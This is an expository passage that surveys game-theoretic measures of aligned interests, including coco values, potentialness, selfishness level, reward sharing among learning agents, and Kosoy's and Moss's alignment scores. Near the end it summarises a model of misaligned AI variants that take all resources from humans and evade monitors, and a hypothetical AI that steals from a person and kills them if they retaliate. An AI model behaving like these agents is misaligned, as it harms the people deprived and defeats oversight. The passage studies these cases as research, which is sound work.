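Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, which is better for each whatever the other does, and they earn $400 in total. The best outcome in the team game is 340 each, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. In the zero-sum game, both choose the beach, which is worth 100 to the first vendor and −100 to the second. The coco value is therefore 340 + 100 = 440 for the first vendor and 340 − 100 = 240 for the second. They can achieve these values if the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

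The zero-sum part also identifies which player is in the stronger position. Hausken had complained that a single number for the pair could not do this. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) gives an example in which one player can pay $1 to give the other $101. A selfish player would not do so, but under the coco value the beneficiary pays the first player $51, which leaves each with $50. Neither player has an advantage here, because the first can refuse to act and leave both with nothing.

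Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One is that adding a choice equivalent to a mixture of existing choices, such as a second copy of defection, does not change the value. Another is that having an extra choice never lowers a player's value. For two players who can make payments, the coco value also matches the main earlier theories of bargaining with threats, including John Nash's. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value for strategic games that equals the coco value when there are two players.

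These properties require payoffs to be amounts of money and players to care only about the average amount they get. In the dilemma, the coco value is 3 each. If we double the row player's payoffs, it becomes 5.5 for the row player and 4.5 for the column player. Now only the column player cooperates, and the row player hands over 4.5 of the 10 it gets by defecting. This advice is sensible if the row player really earns twice as many dollars, but meaningless if the doubling is only a change of scale.

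Candogan and colleagues object to the split because it changes when the nonstrategic part changes. In their example, each player gets 1 for one choice and −1 for the other, regardless of what the other player does. This is already a potential game, but half of its variation goes into the zero-sum part, so the team part is not the nearest potential game. The objection matters for predicting learning, but for measuring shared interests, an even split seems a reasonable score for two players who don't affect each other.

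### Potentialness and learning

The distance from a potential game doubles when all the payoffs double. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, remove this dependence by comparing the sizes of the potential and harmonic parts:

potentialness = p / (p + q)

Here p is the square root of the sum of the squared gains in the potential part, over all the moves a single player can make, and q is the same quantity for the harmonic part. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. In the first mixture above, each gain has size 3 in the potential part and size 2 in the harmonic part, so p is 6, q is 4 and potentialness is 0.6. In the second mixture, potentialness is 1/3.

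Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each of several combinations of players and actions, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. Both the average potentialness and its spread fell as the games grew larger. Among games of the same size, those with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, in which each player would get a lower payoff by changing only their own action.

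Bichler and colleagues then simulated players who learn by online mirror descent. In each round, every player multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's current expected payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The players started with equal probabilities for all their actions and had 2,000 rounds. A run counted as converged if no player could then improve their payoff by more than one part in a hundred million.

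Learning rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6. One reason is that this kind of learning can settle only at a strict equilibrium, and games with low potentialness often have none. Exact calculations for two-by-two games show that no game with potentialness below about 0.37 has a strict pure equilibrium, and every game above about 0.63 has a pure equilibrium. But even among random games with a strict equilibrium, Bichler and colleagues found that players reached equilibrium more often when potentialness was higher. The same was true with 25 random starting points per game.

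These are averages, and the share of starting points that led to equilibrium varied widely among games with similar potentialness. The measure is therefore much better at predicting the behaviour of a large set of games than of any one game.

Bichler and colleagues also studied auctions and contests. The all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins, had the lowest potentialness. It has no pure equilibrium when bidders know how much the others value the prize, and learning did not converge. Potentialness was much higher in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and Tullock contests, in which a player's share of the prize is proportional to their bid, and learning converged in all three. The number of possible bids had little effect on potentialness.

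Bichler and colleagues looked for a threshold by mixing the potential and harmonic parts of each auction or contest in different proportions and running the learning rule from 100 random starting points. Learning began to converge once potentialness passed a certain level, which differed from game to game but was always the point at which a strict pure equilibrium appeared. For these games, searching the payoff table for a strict equilibrium would therefore have given the same prediction without calculating potentialness.

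The all-pay auction becomes easier to learn when bidders have private information. Bichler and colleagues gave each of two bidders up to four possible valuations of the prize, and each bidder knew only their own valuation. The potentialness of every auction and contest they tried rose with the number of possible valuations. With two or four valuations, the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium and learning converged to it.

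These results are not evidence that players do well in games with high potentialness. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt both have a potentialness of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning converged to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, if both hunters start by choosing the stag half the time, a hare is worth 2.5 on average and the stag only 2, so they learn to hunt hares.

### Which distance, and from which potential games

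In the first mixture of coordination and matching pennies, the row player gets 4 when the coins match and −1 when they don't, and the column player gets 2 when they match and 1 when they don't. Both players prefer a match, so this is really a coordination game. If we rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, the game becomes pure coordination and its potentialness rises from 0.6 to 1, although the players' preferences haven't changed.

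Doubling only the row player's payoffs has a similar effect on all four example games.

| Game | Potentialness | After doubling the row player's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.91 |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.76 |
| Pure coordination | 1 | 0.75 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0.25 |

The potentialness of the Battle of the Sexes also depends on the payoffs chosen. It is 0.94 in the version that Bichler and colleagues used. In Candogan and colleagues' version, the players get 3 and 2 if they meet at one event, 2 and 3 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they fail to meet. This version is an exact potential game, but it would not be one if the row player's payoffs were doubled.

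Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposition of Games*, point out that the three parts of a game change when one player's payoffs are rescaled or a choice is listed twice, though neither should make a strategic difference. If the row player in matching pennies has two equivalent ways of showing tails, the game is no longer purely harmonic, and its potentialness rises from 0 to 0.23. An exact potential game, however, remains one after a choice is duplicated, because the payoff changes around each cycle still sum to zero.

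They replace the single decomposition with a family of decompositions, each with two sets of weights. The first set covers a player's own choices, and when a choice is duplicated, its weight is divided between the two copies. The second set multiplies a player's gains before one looks for a potential, and may depend on what the other players do. When a game is changed by duplication or rescaling, some other member of the family splits the new game in a way that corresponds to the old split.

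This makes the decomposition consistent, but a game then has no single nearest potential game. Abdou and colleagues prove that two sets of weights always give the same decomposition only if they are proportional to each other. Choosing the weights that bring the game closest to a potential game would correctly put the first mixture at distance 0, but it can also put games with opposed payoffs there. In a two-by-two game, the second set can give each of the four gains around the cycle its own weight. If at least one gain is positive and at least one is negative, some choice of weights makes them cancel. Every two-by-two game with a strict pure equilibrium is then at distance 0, including the zero-sum game in which each player's first choice lowers the other's payoff by 1.

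## The weight on the other player's payoff that makes cooperation stable

Another measure is based on the harm that one player's choice does to the other, which the distance from a potential game leaves out. It is the smallest weight that each player must give to the other's payoff, alongside their own, for the outcome with the highest total payoff to be an equilibrium. A weight of 0 means that selfish players already have no reason to leave that outcome. The larger the weight, the further apart the players' interests are.

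### Two scales for one threshold

A player's payoff changes from *a* to *a* + λ*b*, where *b* is the other player's payoff and λ is the weight on it. If λ is 0, the player is selfish, and if it is 1, the player counts both payoffs equally. Zizzo, who proposed game harmony, calls this change a harmony transformation.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead add a fraction α of the players' total payoff to each player's own. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium in pure strategies. With two players, the new payoff is a + α(a + b), or (1 + α)a + αb. Dividing by 1 + α doesn't change anyone's preferences, so the two scales are related by

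λ = α/(1 + α)

In the example dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3λ by cooperating and 5 + 0λ by defecting, so cooperation is stable when λ is at least 2/3. If each player instead adds α times the sum of both payoffs to their own, cooperation is stable when 3 + 6α is at least 5 + 5α, so the selfishness level is 2.

| Game | λ needed | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2/3 | 2 |
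| Stag hunt | 0 | 0 |
| Pure coordination | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 1 | infinite |

In matching pennies, b is always −a, so a + λb is (1 − λ)a. The loser still wants to switch at any λ below 1. At λ = 1, every weighted payoff is 0 and neither player has a reason to switch, but no finite α gives λ = 1.

This infinite score is less informative than it looks. The total in matching pennies is always 0, so every outcome is a best joint outcome. If we allow mixed strategies, both players tossing a coin is an equilibrium with the highest possible total, and the selfishness level drops to 0. Apt and Schäfer note that any constant-sum game scores 0 if it has a pure equilibrium and infinity if it doesn't. The zero-sum game in which each player's first choice takes 1 from the other has a pure equilibrium, so it gets the same score as pure coordination. The measure detects whether selfish choices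 reduce the total payoff, which they can't do in a constant-sum game.

### Gain and harm

With two players, the weight λ needed to prevent a switch is the switching player's gain divided by the other player's loss. In the dilemma, a defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 3, so λ must be 2/3. Apt and Schäfer use a similar ratio, the appeal factor, which divides the gain by the fall in the total payoff. If several switches are tempting, the one with the largest ratio sets the threshold. Listing a choice twice therefore has no effect on the threshold. Adding the option to stay at home and give the other driver a present also has no effect, although it lowered the correlation in pure coordination from 1 to −0.99.

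Two Prisoner's Dilemmas can also have the same correlation but need different values of λ. Zizzo's examples, rescaled to whole numbers, include one with payoffs of 11, 8, 4 and 0 and another with payoffs of 9, 5, 2 and 0. Both have a correlation of −0.76, but cooperation needs a λ of 3/8 in the first and 4/5 in the second, because the gain from defecting in the second is much larger relative to the harm to the other player.

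In a symmetric dilemma where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, λ is (T − R)/(R − S). This equals greed/(1 − greed), where greed is the temptation to defect, T − R, as a share of the whole range of payoffs, T − S. The formula doesn't include P, the payoff for mutual defection. That is a weakness for predicting what people do, because experiments by Gächter and colleagues found that the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, most reliably affected cooperation. Two of their games have almost the same λ (0.21 and 0.22), but cooperation was 12 to 14 percentage points higher in the one with the lower P.

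The selfishness level also applies to larger groups. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, each cooperator pays c and gives b to every other player, and the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). If b is 2 and c is 1, the level falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, because each cooperator helps more people. In a public goods game, a central authority multiplies all contributions and divides the result equally among the players. If it doubles them, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.98 with a hundred, because contributors get back less of what they put in. Apt and Schäfer point out that experimenters have observed more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

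Regard for others can still raise the total payoff when the level is infinite. In one model of a shared resource, each player takes a fraction, and its value to the player is that fraction times the fraction left over. The total is highest when the players together take half. Near that point, a player who takes slightly more gains noticeably while the total barely falls, so no finite α makes the optimum stable. But two selfish players in the symmetric equilibrium already get 89 per cent of the best total, and with an α of 2 they get 99 per cent. The level doesn't reflect this because it requires the exact optimum to be stable.

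### Why a large enough weight works

Zizzo proves as follows that some λ between 0 and 1 is always sufficient. Take an outcome with the highest total, where the players get a and b. Suppose the first player could switch and get a higher payoff a′, leaving the other with b′. The total can't rise, so the other player must lose at least as much as the switcher gains. A weight of (a′ − a)/(b − b′) removes the incentive to switch, and this ratio is at most 1.

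Zizzo also claims that with a large enough λ the outcome becomes payoff dominant, which here means that both players like it at least as much as any other equilibrium. This follows from the same argument, but the definition allows ties. If two outcomes tie for the highest total, as the two sides of the road do, both are payoff dominant, and the players still don't know which to choose. If only one outcome has the highest total, both players strictly prefer it once λ is close enough to 1.

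The λ needed for both players to prefer the outcome with the higher total payoff may be well above the λ needed to make that outcome an equilibrium. In another of Zizzo's examples, one equilibrium gives the players 1 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The first has the higher total and is an equilibrium even at λ = 0, but the second player prefers the other until λ reaches 2/3.

Zizzo calls an equilibrium risk dominant if the product of the two payoffs is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. By that definition, hunting the stag together is risk dominant even for selfish hunters, because its product is 16 and the product for hunting hares is 4. This result depends on where the payoff scale starts. If we subtract 5 from every payoff, the products for selfish hunters become 1 and 9, and hunting hares is risk dominant at every λ. Zizzo avoids this problem by drawing all payoffs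 from between 0 and 1.

The usual definition of risk dominance, from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, compares what the players would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A selfish hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag and 2 by leaving the hares, so the hares are risk dominant. If each hunter puts weight λ on the partner's payoff, these losses become 1 + 4λ and 2 − λ, and the stag is risk dominant only if λ is above 1/5. In a two-by-two game with a single best outcome, the claim holds under the usual definition for λ close enough to 1, but the threshold differs from the one under Zizzo's definition.

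The bad equilibrium, in which both players hunt hares, remains even at λ = 1. A hunter whose partner is after hares gets 2 + 2 = 4 by doing the same and only 0 + 3 = 3 by trying for the stag. But the hunters need less trust in each other, because hunting the stag is the better choice once the partner's probability of doing so exceeds 1/6, down from 2/3 at λ = 0.

Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure, the smallest α at which every equilibrium has the highest total. They found it unpromising because it is often infinite. In one of their examples, both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can raise either payoff by switching alone, so this remains an equilibrium however much they care about each other.

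### The problem of units

A weight on another player's payoff has a definite meaning only if the two payoffs are in comparable units. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level stays the same if we multiply everyone's payoffs by the same positive number. It can change if we multiply only one player's payoffs.

For example, doubling the row player's payoffs in the dilemma makes the total payoff highest when the row player exploits the column player. The column player accepts this outcome when 10λ ≥ 1 + 2λ, so the λ needed falls from 2/3 to 1/8.

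Choosing the target outcome in advance and giving each player a separate weight avoids part of this problem. For mutual cooperation to be stable after the doubling, the row player needs a weight of 4/3 and the column player a weight of 1/3. Both were 2/3 before. The product of the two weights is 4/9 in both cases and stays the same under any rescaling. But someone still has to choose the target outcome, and they can't do so by finding the highest total payoff unless the players' payoffs are in comparable units.

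### Sharing rewards

Players who don't care about each other can create the same incentives by contract. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), each player keeps a share s of their own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. This requires a currency that everyone values equally. With two players, the weight each places on the other's payoff relative to their own is λ = (1 − s)/s.

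Willis and colleagues also set a stricter test than equilibrium, because players may fail to coordinate on an equilibrium or may doubt that the others will do their part. They define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest s at which cooperating is best whatever the others do. In the example dilemma it is 3/5, which corresponds to the same λ of 2/3. When λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is a version of Chicken, so cooperating is best only against a defector.

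The stag hunt scores very differently on the stricter test. Willis and colleagues give a level of 2/3 for a version in which two hunters who both go after hares get 1 each. In the version used here they get 2 each, which leaves no acceptable s because a hunter who tries for the stag alone now lowers the total from 4 to 3. Each hunter would have to give away two thirds of any catch, and so care twice as much about the partner's payoff as about their own. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total in every case.

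With more than two players, the weight needed for stable cooperation depends on who affects whom. Consider a dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives the other players a total of 3, split equally among them. Suppose each player keeps a share of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest share it can keep without gaining from defection is 3/4 with two players, 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten. In each case, it weights each other player's payoff 1/3 as much as its own, but it keeps less as the number of players grows because it shares with more of them.

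If three players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, equal sharing again lets them keep 3/5 of their payoffs. They can keep 3/4 if each instead gives a quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits them. Willis and colleagues call the largest share players can keep with such targeted transfers the general self-interest level.

A contract that makes cooperation best for everyone may still be hard to agree on. In one version of Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract, so they have no reason to sign.

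### Thresholds for learning agents

The incentives in games that unfold over many steps can't be read off a payoff table. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the threshold by training agents to play three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments.

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples, which regrow more slowly when few are left in a patch and never regrow once a patch is empty.
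- In Clean Up, seven agents also collect apples, but apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group.

The agents learned independently by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Willis and colleagues started each game with one agent and gradually added the rest, without any reward sharing. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Willis and colleagues then lowered the share s of its own reward that each agent kept, in steps, and trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. Starting from selfish behaviour made the test harder, because the agents had to unlearn it. The estimated self-interest level is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically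 worse than the highest measured.

In Commons Harvest, the agents collected an average total of 295 apples when each kept 33 per cent and 540 when each kept 29 per cent, so the threshold for stable cooperation lies between these shares. This corresponds to a weight λ of between 1/3 and 2/5 on each other agent's payoff. In Clean Up, the threshold is between 25 and 29 per cent, or a λ between 2/5 and 1/2. One agent there became a full-time cleaner, harvesting nothing and receiving only its share of the others' apples.

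The evidence for a difference between the two games is weak. Willis and colleagues trained only five sets of agents per game and counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. The result for Clean Up at 29 per cent had a p-value of 0.06, so with the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimated range.

The estimates also depend on the learning procedure. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only learned to play alone, the group reached cooperation with slightly less reward sharing than the threshold, but more slowly. In Commons Harvest, even agents with a fully shared reward earned less together than one agent could earn alone, so the benchmark was what these learners achieved rather than the best possible play.

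In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Agents often failed to learn this when other players were not introduced gradually during training. That failure caused their poor results, and putting more weight on others' rewards did not fix them.

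### An AI that divides resources with people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a similar weight in a model of how an AI population and a human population divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, which is worth u(x) to them. The AI turns each unit it keeps into κ units of its own goal. If it no longer needs humans to be productive, its payoff is

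(1 − w)κ(1 − x) + w·u(x)

where w is the weight on the human payoff. In terms of the earlier scale, λ is w/(1 − w).

An AI that depends on human labour or infrastructure may leave humans a share even if w is 0, because its own output would otherwise fall. Now suppose that it doesn't need them, that they cannot impose any cost on it, and that it can dictate the division. Giving up a first small amount costs it (1 − w)κ per unit and brings it w·u′(0), where u′(0) is the value to humans of their first unit. It shares something only if

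w > κ/(κ + u′(0))

This is the same as requiring λ to exceed κ/u′(0), the AI's gain from keeping a little more divided by the human loss.

Humans need more than a first small share to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni derives the condition for this in the same way, but evaluates u′ at the share that restores their earlier payoff. The model's worked example uses u(x) = 1 − e^(−mx), where m is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, m was 1 and humans had all the resources. The share they need is therefore 1/m, and the required λ is e (about 2.7) times the λ needed for any sharing. If κ equals m, the AI shares something when w is above 0.5 and restores the earlier payoff when w is above 0.73. If κ is ten times m, these thresholds are 0.91 and 0.96.

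The required weight approaches 1 if an extra unit's value to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to humans. Mohseni assumes such growth for AI systems with insatiable goals. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's, the weight does not change. Mohseni accepts that a figure such as 0.9 is meaningless without a choice of units for the two payoffs, although the weight approaches 1 in any fixed units.

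The choice of benchmark also matters. If κ is at least m, the total of the two payoffs is highest when the AI keeps everything, which a selfish AI will do. The selfishness level of this game is therefore 0, the same as for pure coordination, even though humans get nothing. Mohseni's condition gives a more sensible answer because it compares humans with their earlier position instead of relying on the total.

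Even a weight large enough to make cooperation stable may not last, since an AI that gives resources away has less to grow with. Mohseni considers AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share. Misaligned variants leave humans nothing, but they lose some of their resources if monitors detect them. The misaligned variants spread unless their expected loss is at least the share that the aligned ones leave. If that share is 20 per cent and a detected variant loses half its resources, monitors have to detect at least 40 per cent of the misaligned variants to stop them spreading.

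## How well one player's actual choice serves the other

The weight a player gives to another's payoff describes how much the player cares, which is hard to observe. A measure could instead be based on what the player does. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed such a measure in reply to Turner's *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, and Turner added a note to the question saying that this solved the problem.

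### Kosoy's measure

Call the players A and B. To find how well B serves A, hold A's strategy fixed and work out what A would get from each strategy that B could choose. The alignment of B with A is then

(A's actual payoff − A's worst payoff) / (A's best payoff − A's worst payoff)

where the best and worst are over B's possible choices. If either player randomises, the payoffs are averages. The result is 1 if B could not have done better for A and 0 if B could not have done worse.

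In the example dilemma, if A cooperates, A gets 3 when B cooperates and 0 when B defects. If A defects, A gets 5 when B cooperates and 1 when B defects. So whatever A does, B scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and a B who cooperates 70 per cent of the time scores 0.7.

| Game | A's choice, B's choice | How well B serves A | How well A serves B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
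| Prisoner's Dilemma | A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | both hunt the stag | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | both hunt hares | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | both show heads (A wins) | 1 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | both toss their coins | undefined | undefined |
| Pure coordination | both drive on the left | 1 | 1 |

The measure scores each player's choice separately, as Turner wanted, so it can distinguish an exploiter from the player being exploited. The two scores can differ even when both players are selfish. Suppose each picks a number from 0 to 10, A gets the sum of the two numbers, and B gets B's number minus A's. Both do best by picking 10. B's choice is then the best possible for A and scores 1, while A's choice is the worst possible for B and scores 0. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, which doesn't show this difference.

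Changing the units of either player's payoffs does not change the score. Listing a choice twice does not change it either, because the best and worst payoffs stay the same.

Kosoy describes the score as a measure of impact alignment, which is about how an agent's actions actually affect whether someone else gets what they want. Researchers contrast this with intent alignment, which is about what the agent is trying to do.

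### Where B's own payoffs come in

The formula does not include B's payoffs, so B can score 1 in matching pennies by letting A win on purpose, even though the players' interests are completely opposed. The score also treats the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt alike, since B serves A by cooperating in one and by hunting the stag in the other, and the games differ only in whether B has a reason to serve A.

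Kosoy suggests accounting for B's incentives by assuming that B plays a best response to A's strategy, or that the two are in a Nash equilibrium. If B plays a best response and B's choice affects A's payoff, the score is 0 in any constant-sum game and 1 in any common-payoff game. The Prisoner's Dilemma also scores 0, because B defects. The stag hunt scores 1, 0 or 2/3, depending on which of its three equilibria the hunters are in.

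One participant in the discussion objected that Kosoy's formula scores an action, whereas Turner had asked about agents and their incentives. People who call an AI system aligned expect it to act well in many situations, and a score for one choice in one game cannot show that it will. We could treat the system's whole program as its strategy and everything it ever does as the game, but a high score would then mean little more than that its behaviour turns out well for people, which was already the goal.

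The best-response assumption partly answers this objection, because it makes the score depend on what B wants. The score still covers only one game at a time.

### When B's choice makes no difference

In the equilibrium of matching pennies, A shows heads half the time and gets 0 on average whatever B does. The best and worst payoffs B can give A are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens in pure coordination if A picks a side of the road by tossing a coin.

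Kosoy's remedy lets B move after seeing A's choice. In matching pennies, B then always shows the other side and scores 0, and in pure coordination B always picks the same side and scores 1. But this changes the game. In the stag hunt, B will copy A, so A can safely hunt the stag, and the score is 1. Letting B move second has removed the problem of trust that makes the stag hunt difficult.

Another suggestion was to set the score to 1 whenever the denominator is zero, because B cannot then act against A's interests. The reply was that B cannot act in A's interests either, so 0 would be just as reasonable and it is better to leave the score undefined. Matching pennies supports leaving it undefined. B scores 1 for showing heads if A shows heads 51 per cent of the time, but 0 if A does so 49 per cent of the time, so no value at 50 per cent would make the score continuous.

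Even a well-defined score can be extreme when B's choice has only a trivial effect on A. The score is divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs B could have given A, which removes any information about the gap's size. When both players hunt hares, B scores 0 because A's hare is worth 2 and would have been worth 3 if B had hunted the stag. If A's hare were worth 2 in either case, the score would be undefined. If it were worth 2.1 when both hunt hares and 2 otherwise, B would score 1, although the players' situation is almost the same in all three versions.

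### The worst choice as a baseline

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) had already used a similar formula to study reciprocity. It defines B's kindness to A as A's payoff minus an "equitable" payoff, divided by the same gap between A's best and worst payoffs. The equitable payoff is halfway between A's highest and lowest payoffs when B is limited to efficient (Pareto-optimal) choices. Kindness equals Kosoy's score minus the score that the equitable payoff would get. It is defined as 0 when B cannot affect A's payoff, and it depends on what B believes A will do, because kindness is a matter of intention.

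In the example dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator has a kindness of 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. Joining a partner who is hunting the stag has a kindness of 0, because it is the best choice for both hunters and the one who joins gives up nothing. It still scores 1 on Kosoy's measure, which doesn't take into account whether B gives up anything to serve A.

*Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) explains why Rabin leaves inefficient choices out of the equitable payoff. Suppose a player gets an extra option that would give both players −100. Nobody would ever take this "murder/suicide" option, but including it in the equitable payoff would make every other choice look kind.

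Kosoy's score has no such protection. Adding this option for B in the example dilemma makes A's payoffs range from −100 to 5. Mutual defection still gives A a payoff of 1, so B's score for defecting rises from 0 to 101/105, or about 0.96. This could be a serious problem in assessing a powerful AI system. If the system could do enormous harm, a choice that does great harm, but much less than the maximum, scores close to 1.

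Leaving out B's inefficient choices would remove the murder/suicide option, but it would make the score undefined in more cases. When A hunts the stag, for example, B's only efficient choice is to join in, so the best and worst payoffs are equal. For an AI system, a more useful baseline may be what people would have had without the system.

### High correlation with bad service

Kosoy's score and the payoff correlation can lead to opposite conclusions about alignment. Suppose an AI system picks one of 100 options for each of two people with different preferences, and the AI values the options at 1 to 100 in order.

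1. The first person values options 1 to 99 at 1 to 99, exactly as the AI does, but values option 100 at 0. The correlation between the AI's values and the person's is 0.94. The AI chooses option 100, which is the worst for the person, and its score is 0.
2. The second person values option 100 at 100 and ranks the others in reverse, from 99 for option 1 down to 1 for option 99. The correlation is −0.94. The AI again chooses option 100, which is the best for the person, and its score is 1.

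The correlation counts all 100 options equally, but the AI takes only one. The correlation is a better guide to how well its choice serves a person when the AI has fewer options. If it can choose only from ten options drawn at random, option 100 is missing nine times out of ten. The AI then picks the best of the ten for the first person and the worst for the second. Its average score is 0.9 for the first person and 0.1 for the second, close to what we would expect from the correlations. So an AI that agrees with a person about most options can serve that person well when its choices are limited, but badly when it can choose from all of them.

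Designers face this problem when they train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that maximising a proxy may not maximise the target, even when the two are positively correlated. It adds that whether stronger optimisation makes the result worse depends on the proxy, the available choices and the environment. In the second person's case, which is an extreme example, a proxy that is wrong about almost everything leads to the best result.

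Agreement about the best option is not always enough either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient training, which gradually makes a model more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. If a bad output gets a higher reward than the best one, maximising the reward can lead to the bad output, as it does for the first person. But training can also stall near a bad output with a mediocre reward, if the model is initially more likely to produce it than the best output and its reward is above the model's initial average. The model may then serve people badly for a long time, even though the output they want most has the highest reward.

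### A measure based on total payoffs

Jonas Moss answered Turner's question with a coefficient based on the sum of the players' payoffs. It compares the actual total with the lowest total in the table and with what the players would have if each could get their own best payoff:

(actual total − lowest total) / (A's highest payoff + B's highest payoff − lowest total)

| Game and outcome | Actual total | Highest total in the table | Sum of the players' highest payoffs | Moss's coefficient |
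|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, both hunt the stag | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Stag hunt, both hunt hares | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Matching pennies, any outcome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pure coordination, both drive on the left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pure coordination, both toss a coin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

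Moss uses the sum of each player's highest payoff. Using the highest combined payoff in the table instead would make the players in a zero-sum game count as perfectly aligned.

This coefficient is defined for both games in which the players toss coins, whereas Kosoy's score is not. But it does not distinguish between the players. When one exploits the other in the example dilemma, the coefficient is 0.375 whichever player is the exploiter. Moss defends a score below 1 here by arguing that alignment requires players to serve their own interests as well as each other's.

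The coefficient also requires both players' payoffs to be in comparable units. If we double the row player's payoffs in the dilemma, mutual cooperation still scores 0.5, but the score for the outcome in which the row player exploits the column player rises to 0.58. In matching pennies, doubling one player's payoffs raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 whenever that player wins, although the players are as opposed as before.

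A low coefficient can have two causes, which Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on the question with Turner, separated. The gap between the actual total and the highest total in the table measures failure to coordinate. The gap between that highest total and the sum of the players' highest payoffs measures conflict of interest, since it exists only if the players cannot both get their best outcome. Hunters who both go after hares lose 4 through poor coordination and nothing through conflict. For mutual defection, each gap is 4. Separating the gaps explains the low score for hares better than a single number does, but including one very good outcome that nobody expects can greatly change the second gap.

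### Cooperating for strategic reasons

Another answer in the discussion uses B's preferences instead of B's actual choice. It assumes that A will see what B does and respond in A's own interest. It then ranks B's choices twice, in a "nice" ordering by how well they turn out for A and a "selfish" ordering by how well they turn out for B. The more similar the two orderings are, the more aligned B is with A.

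In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A will defect whatever B does. B's cooperation is then better for A and worse for B, so the players rank B's choices in opposite orders and B is fully misaligned. In the stag hunt, A will copy B, so hunting the stag is better for both and B is fully aligned, even if the hunters would in fact end up with hares. However, the method cannot distinguish the complete opposition of matching pennies from the complete agreement of pure coordination. If A moves second in matching pennies, A always wins, so B's two choices are equally good for A and equally good for B. B's choices are also tied for both players in pure coordination, because A always matches B.

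Its author gave an argument for ignoring what B actually does. Suppose a powerful AI can steal from a person. The person would lose 10 and the AI would gain 2. If the person steals from the AI, the AI kills the person. The AI steals, the person does nothing, and the AI is clearly misaligned.

Suppose the person becomes as powerful as the AI and can steal from it on the same terms, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some decision theories recommend cooperating in this game with an agent who reasons the same way, and if both players follow such a theory, neither steals. Kosoy's score for the AI then rises from 0 to 1, although the AI's preferences have not changed. The two orderings are opposite in both situations, so by that measure the AI remains fully misaligned.

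The higher score correctly describes impact, since the person is better off. But it is a poor predictor of what the AI would do if the person lost that power.

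## Individual and collective alignment in delegation games

Kosoy's score depends both on what an agent wants and on how it plays. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure the two separately in a setting where several people each delegate their decisions to an AI agent. They define a separate measure for each of four failures. An agent may want something different from the person it acts for, or it may pursue the right aim badly. The agents may also have conflicting aims, or fail to work together even when their aims are compatible.

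### Two cars and their passengers

The people in a delegation game are called principals. Each has one agent, and only the agents act. The game has two payoff tables for the same outcomes, one for the agents and one for the principals.

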